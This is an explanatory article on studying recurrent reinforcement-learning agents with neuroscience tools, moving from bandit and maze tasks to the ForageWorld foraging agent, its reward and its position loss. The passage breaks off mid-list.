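# Using neuroscience methods to study deep reinforcement-learning agents in open-ended navigation tasks

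## Recurrent agents and the tools borrowed from neuroscience

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network, called an agent, acts in an environment, usually simulated, and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's connection weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Researchers mostly judge an agent by its reward curve, a plot of average reward against the amount of training.

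Two agents can earn the same reward in different ways. Suppose both forage in the same simulated landscape. One returns to places where it has found food before, while the other walks wide loops and eats whatever it comes across. If food is plentiful, both survive equally well and their reward curves coincide. In a landscape with less food, the looping agent may starve, which an observer could not have predicted from the curves. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, point out that the field has thousands of benchmarks but no standard methods for analysing or comparing what agents do in them. Their test case is ForageWorld, a large simulated landscape with food, water and predators. In a later post under the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) contrast such tasks with the video game Pong, where a high score shows that the agent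 can return the ball, because there is no other way to score well. They propose studying agents in complex worlds with methods that neuroscientists developed for animals.

### Learning from reward

An agent's policy gives each available action a probability, and the agent usually draws its next action from those probabilities. Training aims to maximise the expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

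$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to meals far in the future when choosing what to do now. A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from its current situation.

A model-free agent learns to choose actions from reward and has no separate component built to simulate its environment. A model-based agent does. For example, the game-playing system MuZero learns to predict what follows from a move and searches through simulated sequences before it acts. The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because a model-free agent's value function also predicts something about the future. But its output is a single number, which doesn't describe the events that would lead to it.

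The ForageWorld agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used model-free algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) sets out one round of it. The algorithm runs the current policy to collect a batch of experience, estimates an advantage for each action taken, and then adjusts the policy and the value function on that batch. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ measures how much better an action was than the policy's average behaviour in that situation. A large adjustment on the strength of one batch can ruin a working policy, so PPO compares the new probability of each action with the old one. Writing $r_t$ for the ratio of the two, it maximises the average of

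$$\min\left(r_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

where clipping holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, for example, an action that turned out well and had a probability of 0.10 brings no further gain to the objective once its probability passes 0.12.

This objective does not refer to maps, memories or plans. If a trained network contains something like them, an analyst has to find out whether it is there because it helped to earn reward or because the researchers added a training objective that called for it.

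### Memory in a partly seen world

An environment is partially observable when the current observation does not contain everything an agent needs to act well, so memory helps. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Battleship, a game in which a player fires at squares of a grid to sink hidden ships. In the hardest version, the agent observes only whether its last shot hit, so to avoid firing at the same square twice it must remember where it has fired and what happened. An easier version displays all past hits and misses, which makes memory unnecessary, and a third also displays the ships.

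A recurrent neural network keeps such a record in its hidden state, the vector of unit activations that it carries from one timestep to the next. The simplest version computes the new hidden state $h_t$ from the new observation $o_t$ and the last hidden state:

$$h_t = \sigma(W o_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Training sets the weights $W$, $U$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Many designs also take the previous action as an input. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues, 2026) shows that the way the network incorporates this action can make a large difference to how well an agent predicts and acts. This matters in Battleship because an agent learns little from a "hit" without knowing which square it targeted.

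Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long delays. The training signal has to pass backwards through every intervening step, and it tends to shrink to nothing or blow up on the way. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory (LSTM) ease the problem with gates, which are learned controls on what the network keeps. A GRU computes a candidate state $\tilde{h}_t$ and blends it with the old one:

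$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

Each entry of the gate $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and applies to one unit ($\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication). A unit whose gate stays near 0 holds its value for many steps. The LSTM also uses gates to hold values, but it carries a second vector, the cell state, alongside the hidden state.

In the ForageWorld agent, a GRU with 512 units feeds two small output layers, one for the policy and one for the value estimate. Researchers normally freeze the weights before analysing such an agent. The hidden state is then the agent's only memory within an episode, so anything it has learned about a new landscape must be stored in those 512 numbers.

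Comparing an agent's score with that of a memoryless agent can be a misleading way to measure its use of memory. Tao and colleagues found that in several simulated walking tasks, recurrent agents that saw only part of the body's state outperformed memoryless agents that saw all of it. Remembering the hidden part cannot explain that advantage, so some other property of the recurrent network must have helped.

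### Six families of tools

Movement analysis requires only a record of an agent's positions. Turning angles, step lengths and return visits show how the agent covers its environment and when it switches from one way of moving to another. Simmons-Edler and colleagues draw on studies of desert ants, which search in widening loops after an experimenter displaces them from the nest, and of mice, which first explore a labyrinth broadly and later run directly to places they know.

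Choice models use an agent's decisions as data. The usual form is a generalized linear model (GLM), a regression that predicts an outcome by passing a weighted sum of variables through a fixed function. When a GLM is fitted to a forager's choices among food patches, its weights indicate whether past yield, danger or distance predicts where the forager goes next. Animal behaviour researchers fit similar models to find out how an animal trades off food against risk and effort.

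Three further families of methods analyze the network's activity. A decoder, or probe, is a simple model, usually linear, that an analyst trains on recorded hidden states to predict some variable. It shows what information can be read from the hidden state; neuroscientists have used decoders to reconstruct a rat's position from the firing of cells in its hippocampus. Unit tuning plots how a single unit's activity varies with position, speed or some other variable. Researchers used this method to find place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when the animal is in one particular spot. Dynamical analysis treats the hidden state as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and looks for states in which the point settles or cycles it repeats. Researchers use it to study how a network retains information over time. In mice, for instance, the activity of the cells that signal head direction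 stays on a ring, and the position on the ring follows the direction of the head.

Tuning is the oldest of the three, and perhaps the weakest guide to what matters for performance. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) reviews several studies in which the selectivity of single units mattered far less for performance than neuroscientists had assumed. In some networks, strong selectivity was associated with worse performance.

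Ablation and intervention test what causes an agent's behaviour. Ablation removes part of the agent, its training or its world to see what changes. Intervention changes the hidden state directly to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. The animal counterparts are lesions and optogenetics, a technique that uses light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment of this kind, in which researchers found cells in the dorsal striatum of mice, a region deep in the brain, whose activity tracked the vigour of movement. When they suppressed those cells, the mice moved less vigorously.

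### Behaviour first

Krakauer and colleagues argue that neural activity is hard to interpret until someone has described the behaviour it serves and broken that behaviour down into component processes. They use the mouse experiment as an example. It followed from earlier behavioural work suggesting that people with Parkinson's disease move slowly because they have less implicit motivation to move fast. Without that work, the experimenters would have known that the cells affect vigour but could not have explained why.

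Part of their case is that one behaviour can have several mechanisms. Barn owls and gerbils both locate sounds in the dark. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed an algorithm for this task that delays the signal from one ear and detects when it coincides with the signal from the other. Knowing from the algorithm what to look for, physiologists later confirmed most of its predictions in the owl's brain. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm and circuit.

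Krakauer and colleagues also warn against inferring psychological abilities from neural recordings alone. Mirror neurons fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual do the same, and many researchers concluded that the cells let the monkey understand what the other is doing. Krakauer and colleagues object that the experiments included no independent behavioural test of understanding. Work on artificial agents can have the same problem when an analyst decodes an agent's future position from its hidden state and describes the result as planning without a separate behavioural test.

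A third piece of evidence, a study by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, is weaker. They applied lesions, tuning curves and other standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor running three video games, and failed to recover the chip's known architecture. Krakauer and colleagues themselves note that the "behaviour" in that study was ten seconds of activity with nobody playing. A chip is also an odd substitute for a brain. Lindsay considers trained networks a fairer test of the methods because their simple units sum weighted inputs, roughly as neurons do.

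Yael Niv goes further in *The Primacy of Behavioral Research for Understanding the Brain* (2021), arguing that purely behavioural research is essential and that prominent funders and some journals are wrong to treat it as subsidiary to neural data. The more moderate position of Krakauer and colleagues seems a better guide for studying agents. The owl and gerbil examples show that behaviour alone does not always reveal the algorithm, and Krakauer and colleagues accept a division of labour in which behavioural work supplies understanding and interventions test causality.

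### What the analyst of agents has

Artificial agents are much easier to study than animals. Chris Olah lists the advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can see all the connection weights, record every unit without noise for as many inputs as they want, and return later to the same unchanged units. Different teams can study the identical network, whereas no two animals have identical brains. Networks are also easy to edit. Olah cites a case in which researchers removed features from a game-playing agent, which blinded it to one kind of enemy but left its other skills intact.

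Exact replay may be the most useful of these advantages for causal questions. Lindsay notes that most artificial networks have no internal noise, so the same inputs from the same starting state produce the same activity. If the random numbers used by the environment and in choosing actions are also fixed, a researcher can run an episode twice, change one unit the second time, and attribute any difference in behaviour to that change.

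Full access to a network does not guarantee that researchers will understand it. When a result from a brain makes no sense, a neuroscientist can suspect an input from an unrecorded region. Lindsay observes that researchers studying an artificial network have no such excuse, and may find that their methods of analysis were the bottleneck. She therefore proposes grading each method by its results. The lowest grade is for null or uninterpretable results, the next is for results that offer some intuition but suggest no experiment, and the third is for results that do suggest one. The top grade requires a prediction that a further experiment has confirmed. By this standard, a clean decoding result is a hypothesis about the agent, and researchers can usually run the intervention that would test it.

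### Planning, remembering and following a habit

Planning means choosing an action by forming possible courses of action and evaluating their predicted consequences. This definition follows *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025). It requires an agent to predict consequences, but not in any particular way. Implicit planning is planning done inside a network that was given no planning algorithm or explicit world model.

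Definitions of planning vary. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reserve "planning" for agents that consult a simulator or a learned model of the environment, and count an agent as implicitly planning if it has neither but behaves as though it plans. An agent could meet this behavioural definition through a large stock of learned rules. Bush and colleagues' definition concerns what happens inside the network, so it requires internal evidence that the agent forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them.

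An agent walking towards a food patch may be planning a route, remembering where the patch is and deciding at each step which way to go, or following a habit, a fixed response to what is in view, such as "keep to the shoreline". Simmons-Edler and colleagues concede that these are very hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. They lead to different behaviour when the environment changes. If a new wall blocks the way, an agent following the habit keeps going as long as the shoreline is in view. The remembering agent still heads for the patch and deals with the wall when it gets there. A planner that has seen the wall can give up the patch in advance, because it has compared the detour with the alternatives. To predict what the agent will do in a situation outside its training, we need to know which of these it is doing. Chung and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that might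 run a red light to save time, where a correct forecast would leave time to intervene.

Their experiments suggest how much knowing an agent's plan helps an observer predict its actions. They trained several agents on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and then trained a separate network to predict each agent's next five actions, counting a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, accuracy was 40% when the network was given only the current state and action, and 87% when it was also given the agent's plan. MuZero's plans are easy to use because they are explicit sequences of states and actions.

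For the model-free agents, the only internal information available was their activations. These moderately improved action prediction for DRC, a recurrent agent that behaves as though it plans, and for IMPALA, which Chung and colleagues class as non-planning. They suggest that the activations may contain plans, or may merely describe the present state in a form that is easier to learn from. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because the activations also improved prediction for IMPALA. An analyst who can predict an agent's future behavior from its hidden state therefore still has to show that the prediction draws on a plan.

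## What bandit tasks and fully observable puzzles can and cannot test

Much of what researchers know about the inner workings of recurrent agents comes from tasks far simpler than foraging across a landscape. One common example is the bandit task, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. The agent repeatedly chooses between two or more arms, each of which gives a reward with an unknown probability. To win often, the agent has to use some trials to find out which arm is best and the rest to pull that arm.

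Bandit tasks suit neuroscience well because each trial yields one choice and one outcome, which leaves few variables to track, and animals can repeat the task thousands of times. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) analysed records of ten mice completing 67,009 trials of a two-choice task whose odds occasionally reversed. Mathematicians have also worked out the best strategy for the simplest bandits, so researchers can measure how far an animal or a network falls short of it.

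### Four counts

Suppose that two arms pay out with fixed probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. A player has had $w_1$ wins and $l_1$ losses on the first arm, and $w_2$ wins and $l_2$ losses on the second. Given the player's choices, the probability of exactly this sequence of outcomes is

$$p_1^{w_1}(1-p_1)^{l_1}\;p_2^{w_2}(1-p_2)^{l_2}$$

This expression does not depend on the order of the trials, so two players with the same four counts have the same evidence about the arms and the same best next choice. After 100 trials there are $4^{100}$ possible histories, about $10^{60}$, but only 176,851 possible sets of counts. As Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) note in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, an optimal player needs to remember only the number of successes and failures on each arm.

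The counts also determine which arm to pull. The Gittins index gives each arm a number that combines its expected payout with the value of what another pull would reveal. When later rewards are discounted, as in the return defined earlier, always pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal.

### Recurrent networks as bandit players

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a 48-unit LSTM on 20,000 bandit problems of 100 trials each. The payout probabilities changed between problems, and the network received its last action and reward as inputs. When they then froze the weights and gave the network new problems, it still tried both arms and settled on the better one. Since the weights were fixed, this learning had to take place in the network's activity. In this effect, known as meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), a slow algorithm trains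 the weights, and the trained network's activity then works as a second, faster learning algorithm.

The network lost less reward than two standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical configuration would probably have done worse. Without the reward input, the network performed at chance. *RL$^2$* (2016) reports a similar experiment in which a recurrent network did almost as well as hand-designed bandit algorithms.

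Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) turned this into a theory of the brain in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. They propose that dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, whose activity then does the fast learning. To test the idea, they gave 48-unit networks several tasks from animal and human experiments. One was a bandit that alternates between stable periods and volatile ones, in which the odds reverse every 25 trials. People adjust more to each outcome in the volatile periods. The networks did too, even with their weights frozen, and about 37% of their units tracked the volatility. The learning rates estimated from the networks' choices were orders of magnitude larger than the rate of 0.00005 used to train the weights.

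Their best-known simulation uses the two-step task. The player chooses between two actions, each of which leads to its own state 80% of the time and to the other action's state 20% of the time. One state gives a reward more often than the other, and the two occasionally swap. Suppose an action leads by the rare route to a state that gives a reward. A model-free learner, which repeats rewarded actions, will choose the same action again, while a model-based learner, which uses knowledge of the routes, will switch because the other action reaches that state more often. The networks switched, as a model-based learner would. Wang and Kurth-Nelson also examined one network in detail and found that its reward prediction errors closely followed those of a model-based algorithm ($r^2 = 0.89$) and were unrelated to those of a model-free one. They concluded that model-free training can produce model-based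 behaviour.

Mikulik and colleagues asked whether such networks keep the same records as an optimal player. They trained 256-unit LSTMs on 20-trial bandit problems, and the LSTMs earned practically the same reward as the optimal player. They then trained one network to translate the LSTM's state into the optimal player's state, and another to translate in the opposite direction. The translation from LSTM to optimal player lost almost nothing that mattered for the choice, but the reverse translation was less accurate. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the LSTM stores more than it needs. For example, the optimal player ends up in the same state after a win, a loss and a win as after a loss, a win and a win, but the LSTM may end up in different states.

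As a control, Mikulik and colleagues also tested untrained networks, and in the bandit tasks even these had states that translated well into those of the optimal player. They suggest that a large random recurrent network gives almost every history its own state, so a flexible enough translator can recover the counts from it. Decoding a variable from a hidden state is therefore weak evidence that training put it there, unless the same decoder does worse on an untrained network.

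When a bandit's odds change over time, old outcomes become less informative, so an optimal player needs something other than the four counts. It keeps a belief about the current odds and updates it after each trial. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) extends the comparison to such tasks and argues that adding modules trained to predict brings a network's internal representation closer to the optimal belief.

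### Reading a strategy from one unit

Ji-An and colleagues trained very small networks to predict individual animals' next choices, rather than to win reward as is usual. Most of the networks had one to four GRU units. Each network received the animal's last action, the state that followed and the reward, and output a probability for each possible next choice. Using data from monkeys, rats and mice, the team compared these networks with more than 30 classical models of learning.

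The tiny networks predicted the animals' choices better than every classical model. Two units were enough for two monkeys on a reversal task and for four rats on a two-step task. The networks needed four units for seventeen mice on a harder version of the two-step task, in which the routes also reversed. Larger networks did no better, which suggests that the animals' choices depended on only a few numbers summarising the past. The method needs a lot of data because a network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with 2 to 10 for a classical model. Depending on the animal, the networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials to outperform the classical models, although pooling data across animals reduced this number considerably.

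With so few units, an analyst can plot everything the network does. In a one-unit network, a single number describes the state, the log odds of choosing action $A_1$ over $A_2$:

$$L(t) = \log \frac{\Pr(A_1)}{\Pr(A_2)}$$

Ji-An and colleagues plotted the trial-to-trial change in $L$ against its current value, with a separate curve for each combination of action and outcome. A simple model-free learner and a Bayesian one produce different curves. After repeated losses, the model-free learner drifts towards indifference ($L = 0$). In the Bayesian learner's model of the task, one arm is good whenever the other is bad, so it treats a loss on one as a win on the other and moves towards a firm preference. After an unexpected win on the less-preferred arm, the model-free learner changes its preference a lot, while the Bayesian learner changes it only a little because its existing belief is strong.

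The network fitted to one monkey's choices had the model-free pattern. Its curves were also bent, which means the monkey's learning rate depended on how strong its preference already was. None of the classical models included this dependence. In a two-unit network, the value of the chosen arm drifted towards the value of the other arm after a loss, whereas in standard models it drifts towards zero. When Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to a standard model, its predictions became nearly as good as the network's.

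They also applied the analysis to a meta-RL agent they had trained on the two-step task. Its curves resembled those of a Bayesian player that infers which state currently gives more reward, not those of model-based reinforcement learning. This weakens the earlier interpretation by Wang and Kurth-Nelson, since both the switching and the prediction errors can arise from other strategies. The match with the Bayesian player was imperfect, because the same preference could lead to slightly different updates depending on earlier inputs. This is consistent with what Mikulik and colleagues suspected, that trained networks retain details of their history that an optimal player would discard.

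### Planning in a maze of 16 cells

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) used a spatial task in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*. Their maze is a 4 × 4 grid whose edges wrap around, so an agent that leaves on one side reappears on the opposite side. Each episode lasts 20 seconds and has its own arrangement of walls and one reward. When the agent finds the reward, it is moved to a random cell and has to return, as often as time allows. The agent has 100 GRU units and receives its location, the positions of all walls, its last action and reward, and the elapsed time, so only the reward's location is hidden.

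This agent has a built-in planning mechanism. It learns a world model that predicts its next location and the location of the goal. Instead of moving, it can perform a rollout, in which it uses the world model to simulate up to eight steps of its own policy. The network then receives the simulated actions as input, along with a prediction of whether they reached the goal. A rollout takes 120 milliseconds and a move takes 400, and the agent learns through training when a rollout is worth the time.

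Five trained agents used rollouts on about 30% of their steps, more often early in a trial and far from the goal. Ninety-four people played the same kind of maze online and took longer to think in the same situations. The agreement on individual moves was modest. The correlation between a person's thinking time and the agent's probability of a rollout was 0.19, and it fell to 0.07 after Jensen and colleagues accounted for distance to the goal.

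The evidence that rollouts improve the agent's choices is much stronger. Jensen and colleagues forced the agents to perform a set number of rollouts just after they first found the reward. Routes back to the reward became shorter as the number of rollouts increased, up to at least 15. When the researchers ran the rollouts but blocked the results from reaching the network, most of the benefit disappeared, so extra computation alone could not explain the improvement. The agent became more likely to take a rollout's first imagined step if that rollout reached the goal, and less likely if it failed. This is planning by the definition given earlier, but it isn't implicit planning, because the designers supplied both the rollout procedure and a component for learning the world model.

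Jensen and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from rats in a similar maze. When a rat pauses, cells in its hippocampus replay sequences of places. The rats were more likely to take the first step of a replayed path if that path reached the goal. Because the researchers did not control the replays, they could not establish whether a replay changed the rat's choice or reflected a choice it was already going to make.

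### When the whole board is visible

In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the player sees every wall, box and target at every step. The best move therefore depends only on the current board, and an agent without memory could in principle play perfectly. As with the walking tasks described earlier, if a recurrent network still does better than a memoryless one, its advantage must come from something other than remembering hidden information.

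Full visibility also makes decoding results weaker evidence about what the agent computes. If an analyst decodes the position of a box from the hidden state, the network may only be passing on the latest observation. A decoder may also predict the agent's next few moves from the board alone, whether or not the agent has a plan. The analyst therefore has to train the same decoder on the observation and count only the improvement that comes from using the hidden state. In the 16-cell maze, for instance, decoding the goal on a later trial would be evidence of memory, because the agent has to remember where it found the reward, but decoding the agent's location would not, because the location is one of its inputs.

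Bandit tasks require memory. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why an agent may have to integrate information over time: it sees only part of its surroundings, or it has to infer from experience what the task is. Only the second reason applies to a bandit player, which has no surroundings to explore, whereas both apply to a forager in an unfamiliar landscape.

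### Questions that need a larger world

The ForageWorld landscape is a grid of 96 × 96 cells (9,216 in total), and the agent sees a window of 9 × 11 cells (99 in total), or about 1% of the world, at a time. A bandit player needs to remember only four counts, but nobody has derived an equivalent summary for ForageWorld. Storing one yes-or-no fact about every cell would take 9,216 entries, or 18 for each of the agent's 512 units, and facts about food go out of date as patches run down and refill. The agent therefore probably has to be selective, and researchers can find out what it keeps only by examining it.

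Several questions that Simmons-Edler and colleagues ask about their agents have no counterpart, or only a trivial one, in the smaller tasks. One is how far an agent's spatial memory reaches. In a bandit, an analyst can estimate how strongly past rewards affect the current choice, as Wang and Kurth-Nelson did for up to 15 trials back, but the arms are not places. In the 16-cell maze, the agent is always told where it is. Another question is which coordinate frame the agent uses. The maze settles this because it gives the location in fixed coordinates and the agent moves up, down, left or right without turning. A forager that sees only its immediate surroundings has to work out its own position, and could do so relative to a fixed point or to its own body.

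The maze also cannot test how an agent decides when to switch from exploring to revisiting, because exploration ends when the agent finds the only reward. A forager that knows three food patches can return to one of them or look for a fourth, and nothing in the landscape signals that it has explored enough. It may also need food, water, rest and safety at the same time. Bandit and maze tasks offer only one kind of reward, so they cannot show how an agent trades one need against another.

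Finally, small tasks make it fairly clear what a good strategy looks like. In Mikulik and colleagues' bandit experiments, ten training runs with different initial weights all ended close to optimal play. A large landscape may allow many workable strategies, so the analyst has to discover which one an agent has learned. Mikulik and colleagues note that optimal solutions are usually unattainable in complex tasks. Their translation method could still compare two trained agents, but they expect it to be hard to generate test experiences that cover enough of what could happen.

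Despite these limits, small tasks have a large advantage. In a one-unit network, the current preference, the action and the reward completely determine the next preference, and one plot shows every case. No study of an agent in an open-ended world has explained a mechanism so fully. Researchers can also use small tasks to check their methods against known answers. Ji-An and colleagues simulated players with known strategies and fitted tiny networks to their choices. The networks predicted those choices as well as the true models did, and the best network had the same number of variables as the player that produced the data.

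In the two-step task, researchers needed such a full description to show that the apparent signs of model-based learning were ambiguous. Similar signs in a forager deserve at least as much caution, and a full description of a forager is much harder to obtain. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not scale easily to more complex tasks. Even for people playing bandits with three or four arms, the networks that best predicted behavior had 5 to 20 units, which is too many to plot in full.

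## ForageWorld, an open-ended survival task, and the agent trained in it

ForageWorld is a video game modified from Craftax, which is based on Crafter, a flat, simplified version of Minecraft. In Crafter, the player has levels of health, food, water and rest (*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, 2021). The last three fall over time, and the player starts to lose health once any of them reaches zero. In *Craftax* (2024), Matthews, Beukman and colleagues rewrote Crafter in JAX, a library that compiles Python code to run on graphics processors (GPUs), and added dungeons, spells and many more creatures. To make ForageWorld, Simmons-Edler and colleagues disabled the Craftax actions that have no use in foraging and changed the food, the predators and the reward.

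In *ForageWorld*, a conference abstract on the same project, Badman, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) explain why they wanted such a world. Most navigation research puts animals in small, fully visible arenas with few obstacles, partly because it is hard to record from a brain in a natural setting, a difficulty that a simulation removes.

### The rules of the world and the memory they require

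At the start of each episode, the program generates a new grid of 96 × 96 cells. It places lakes and cow patches using Perlin noise, a random pattern that varies smoothly across the grid, and adds obstacles that block both sight and movement. The agent starts at the centre. At each step it observes the 9 × 11 cells around it, as well as its health, food, drink, energy and inventory. The view always has the same orientation, so the agent never has to work out which way is up on the grid. It doesn't need to remember its own condition because it observes that at every step, but it has to remember anything more than about five cells away.

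Because each arena is new, the network's weights can hold only what all arenas share, such as their size and the type of terrain where cows appear. The agent has to keep everything else about an arena in its hidden state.

The cows create most of the demand on memory because they appear at fixed places and wander outwards, forming patches with empty land between them. If the maximum of 108 cows were spread evenly over the arena's 9,216 cells, the agent's window would contain 1.2 cows on average, and an agent with no memory could usually walk to one it could see. In ForageWorld, an agent that stays at one patch eats cows faster than they return and eventually has to leave. It can later benefit from remembering where the patch is. The patch stays in the same place for the whole episode, but the number of cows there changes, so a useful memory would include roughly when the agent last ate there.

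Simmons-Edler and colleagues tried limits of 48, 72 and 108 cows and chose the one that gave a good balance between leaving patches and returning to them. Tuning the world to produce the behaviour they wanted to study is reasonable in an experiment on how agents choose between patches, but it makes the amount of revisiting partly a result of the design.

Lakes stay in place and never run dry, so the agent needs to remember only where they are. Predators appear from time to time near food patches, more often at night, and chase the agent when they have a clear line of sight to it. Some attack at close range and others from a distance. The agent benefits from remembering a predator for a few steps after it leaves view, and may benefit from remembering for hundreds of steps which patches were dangerous. The agent can craft a sword for fighting and a pickaxe for removing stone.

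The agent recovers energy only by sleeping, which it can do only when its energy is below half the maximum. It cannot move while asleep, so it needs a place that predators are unlikely to reach, and the best one may be out of view when its energy runs low.

An episode ends when the agent's health reaches zero or after 100,000 steps. Even highly competent agents usually die before the step limit. The next episode begins in a new arena, where the agent's knowledge of the old one is useless.

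### A reward for staying in good condition

Craftax rewards achievements. It has 65 of them, such as collecting wood or defeating a troll, and each pays once per episode. Simmons-Edler and colleagues replaced this with a reward that the agent receives at every step and that depends only on its physical condition:

$$R_t = 0.1 \times \left(1 + \mathrm{sign}(\text{health}_t - 5) + \mathrm{sign}(\text{food}_t - 5) + \mathrm{sign}(\text{drink}_t - 5) + \mathrm{sign}(\text{energy}_t - 5)\right)$$

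The sign function gives +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Suppose that health is 7, food 6, drink 4 and energy 8. Only drink is below the threshold of 5, so the reward is 0.1 × (1 + 1 + 1 − 1 + 1) = 0.3. The threshold is about half the maximum, which is 9 for health in Crafter, according to *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026).

The reward formula gives positive reward when at least two of the four levels are above the threshold of 5, although Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that all four must be. The reward is 0.5 with all four above, 0.3 with three above and one below, and 0.1 with two above and two below. It is negative only when at least three are below. An agent could therefore stay slightly hungry and slightly thirsty for thousands of steps, lose no health, and collect a fifth of the maximum reward. If the training code matches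 the formula, anyone interpreting the agent's choices should rely on the formula rather than the paper's description.

Because the agent can sleep only when its energy is below half, it cannot keep all four signs positive indefinitely. It sometimes has to let its energy fall below half and receive a lower reward until it recovers.

The formula includes no penalty for dying, but death ends all future rewards. The discount factor of 0.99 limits how much those rewards count. A reward 100 steps away has 37% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away has less than 1%. So the agent has a strong incentive to prepare for the next meal or two but very little to prepare for a shortage 500 steps ahead. If it does keep track of patches over longer periods, that is probably because the same memory is repeatedly useful in the short term.

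ForageWorld does not directly reward the agent for exploring, remembering, crafting or avoiding predators. For example, making a pickaxe earns no reward in itself, as it would in Craftax.

### The network and its training

The observation passes through an ordinary feedforward layer, which has no memory, before it reaches the 512-unit GRU and its two output layers. The network has about 6.5 million parameters. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, the GRU's only inputs are the current observation and the previous hidden state. The network therefore does not receive its last action directly and has to use changes in its observations to infer how the agent moved.

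The agent was trained with PPO for 3 billion steps. At five steps per second, roughly the speed at which Matthews and colleagues played Craftax, a person would need 19 years to take that many. The program ran 1,024 copies of the world in parallel and collected 64 steps from each before adjusting the weights, for a total of 65,536 steps per round and about 46,000 rounds. Training took 24 to 48 hours on a single GPU. It was this fast because Craftax runs the world on the same processor as the network. In tests by Matthews and colleagues, the original Crafter ran at most 1,580 steps per second, and at that rate 3 billion steps would take 22 days.

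The hidden state carries over from one 64-step round to the next, but the training signal passes back through at most 64 steps. Training can therefore directly teach the network to store something that becomes useful 50 steps later. The network must learn to store something for 500 steps less directly, for example through a value estimate that already reflects the benefit of knowing where food is.

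Most of the settings are Craftax defaults. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give two learning rates, 0.00025 in the text and 0.0002, the Craftax default, in the table of settings. The difference is small, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the code.

### The auxiliary position loss

In their 2026 post, Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe one change to the standard agent that is specific to this task. A third output layer reports the agent's position relative to where it started, and training penalises the error. If $p_t$ is the true position and $\hat{p}_t$ the reported one, the auxiliary position loss is the average squared distance between them:

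$$L_{\text{aux}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert^2\right]$$

The training algorithm minimises this together with the usual PPO loss:

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + 0.025\, L_{\text{aux}}$$

Suppose the agent is 30 cells to the right of its starting point and 20 cells above it, but outputs 27 and 16. The squared error, measured in cells, is 3² + 4² = 25, which adds 0.625 to the loss.

The agent never receives its position as an input, so the network has to track the agent's movements to output its position, which is path integration. The loss depends only on the present position, so it does not train the network to predict where the agent will go or how the world will change next. The agent is therefore still model-free by the definition used earlier.

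The position layer is small and reads from the same hidden state as the policy and the value estimate. To reduce the position error, the training algorithm changes the weights of the GRU and the feedforward layer before it, as well as those of the position layer. This makes position easier for a simple output layer to read from the hidden state. An analyst who later trains a decoder to find the agent's position there is therefore looking for information that the loss was designed to put there. Without the loss, position decoding falls to chance and performance drops in large arenas.

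The choice of weight strengthens this concern. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared several values and chose 0.025 to balance performance with the quality of the position encoding, so they selected the agent partly because its position was easy to read.

*Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from outside the project, introduces a much simpler foraging world for studying agents that never stop learning. It describes the ForageWorld agent as working very well but needing many parallel environments and privileged information about its global position. The information is privileged because the simulator supplies the correct position during training, which an animal or a robot without a positioning system would not have. This overstates the need for position information in small arenas, where removing the loss that uses it did not reduce performance.

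### The log and the questions it can answer

At every step, Simmons-Edler and colleagues record the full hidden state and more than 30 other variables. The log includes:

- the action, its probability, the entropy of the policy (how undecided the agent is between actions) and the value estimate
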